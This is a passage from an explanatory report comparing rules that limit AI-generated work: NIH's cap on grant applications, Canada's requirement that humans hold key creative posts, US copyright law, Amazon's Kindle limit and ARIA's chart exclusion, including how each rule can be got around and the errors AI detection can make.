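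A laboratory can get around the cap by naming different staff members as lead researcher on different applications. Four colleagues could submit 24 applications between them. Naming them as joint leaders of one application would not help, because the cap also covers joint leadership. NIH does not appear to have published figures on this practice. A rise in first-time lead researchers from laboratories that used to submit more than six applications would be evidence of it, although some of those researchers might really be leading the work.

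### Human creative posts in Canadian programmes

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, counts a programme as Canadian only if humans hold the key creative posts, such as director and screenwriter. The CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2025) set this rule in November 2025 as part of new criteria for a "Canadian program", a category on which broadcasters are obliged to spend money. Producers may use AI as a tool if a human remains in control, and a programme that doesn't meet the criteria can still be broadcast.

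Programmes earn points for each key post that a Canadian holds. They used to need six points out of ten, and a small production with too few posts to reach six had to fill every post with Canadians. The new test requires 60 per cent of the points available to the production. A documentary whose posts are worth five points would need three instead of all five.

The percentage test makes the rule on human positions more important. Without that rule, a producer could use AI for the design and music, leave fewer positions to fill, and reach 60 per cent with fewer Canadians.

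The CRTC describes the requirement slightly differently in two documents. The decision's summary applies it to the key posts in any Canadian production, while the backgrounder refers to the posts "used to qualify as Canadian content". The backgrounder's wording would let a producer use AI in a post whose points the programme did not need to qualify.

The CRTC planned a further consultation on the regulations needed to implement the decision. No published figures appear to show a change in the number of AI-made programmes. Even if the number of certified programmes changed, the effect of the AI rule would be hard to identify, because the same decision changed the points system, added new creative posts and set conditions on copyright ownership.

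### No copyright for purely AI-made works

American law denies copyright to works made entirely by AI. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held in Thaler v. Perlmutter that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Thaler had named his computer system as the only author of a picture. A person who uses AI can still hold copyright in the parts they created. For the comic book Zarya of the Dawn, the US Copyright Office protected the human author's text and arrangement but not the individual AI-generated images.

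Copyright lets a publisher stop competitors from copying a work. Going without it is a serious loss for a film studio that expects to earn money from one title for decades. It matters much less to a publisher that releases thousands of cheap titles and expects few sales from each, since hardly anyone would bother to copy them.

No study appears to have measured whether the exclusion reduces the output of AI-made works. A before-and-after comparison is difficult because the requirement for a human author is much older than generative AI. The requirement did not prevent the surge in AI-made books.

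### Private caps and charts

Companies and trade bodies have set similar rules as terms of business rather than law. In 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing on its Kindle e-book platform to three titles a day and required authors to disclose AI-generated content, according to The Korea Times. That limit still allows 1,095 titles a year, although Luminary's rate in 2025 was more than eight times that.

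The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) has excluded wholly AI-generated tracks from its official music charts since 31 August 2026. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* that a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20. A track now qualifies only if humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the main instruments, and any AI service involved is legal. The test therefore also excludes some partly AI-generated music, such as a track with a human songwriter and an AI singer.

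Listeners can still stream or buy the excluded tracks, so the chart no longer fully reflects what Australians listen to, although ARIA still describes it as a transparent measure of that. ARIA argues that a chart rewarding unlicensed AI output would undermine the recorded music it represents. International industry principles published in July 2026 also require charting tracks to be "substantially human made".

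A private rule can affect more works than a public one if the company controls much of the market. Amazon's limit applies to everyone who self-publishes on Kindle, while the Korean library's refusals affect only deposits and payments.

### Counting works and detecting AI

NIH can enforce its cap by counting the applications under each name. It does not need to know who or what wrote them. An exclusion for AI-made work requires evidence about how someone made it, unless the public body uses a substitute such as preservation value. The rules therefore have different weaknesses:

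| Rule | What officials must establish | A possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's cap | How many applications each person leads | Name a colleague as the lead researcher |
| NIH's exclusion of AI text | Whether AI substantially wrote any section | Reword the text until the software misses it |
| Korean deposit refusals | Whether a book is worth preserving | Publish longer, less repetitive AI-made books |
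| Canadian programme status | Whether a human held each key post | Give a human the title but let AI do the work |
| US copyright exclusion | What a human author contributed | Hide the use of AI |

Detection errors can be serious. If 28,000 of 35,000 applications were essentially human work and NIH's software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those 28,000, 280 honest applications would come under suspicion. Staff would have to clear them by asking for drafts or questioning the applicants. By contrast, a researcher who exceeds the cap loses only the extra applications and is not accused of misconduct.

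The main objection to a cap is that it also penalises prolific applicants who write everything themselves. Under a limit of six applications a year, a researcher with nine good projects cannot apply for three of them, while the cap does not affect someone who submits six AI-written applications undetected. Resubmissions also count, so someone who submits three proposals, has them all rejected and resubmits revised versions within the same year has reached the limit.

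NIH replies that the cap affects few researchers. But the 1.3 per cent figure is from 2024, before the number of awards fell, and more researchers may now need to apply repeatedly to keep a laboratory running. The cap can also be defended as a way to share out reviewers' time, which is scarce whether or not applicants use AI.

The more human and AI-assisted output overlap, the more honest people a cap affects. Almost no one writes three books a day, so Amazon's limit should rarely affect an author who works without AI, though a publisher uploading its older titles might reach it. Some scientists, however, write more than the six applications a year that NIH allows. NIH could raise its limit to, say, 12 to spare them, but each researcher using AI could then submit twice as many applications as now.
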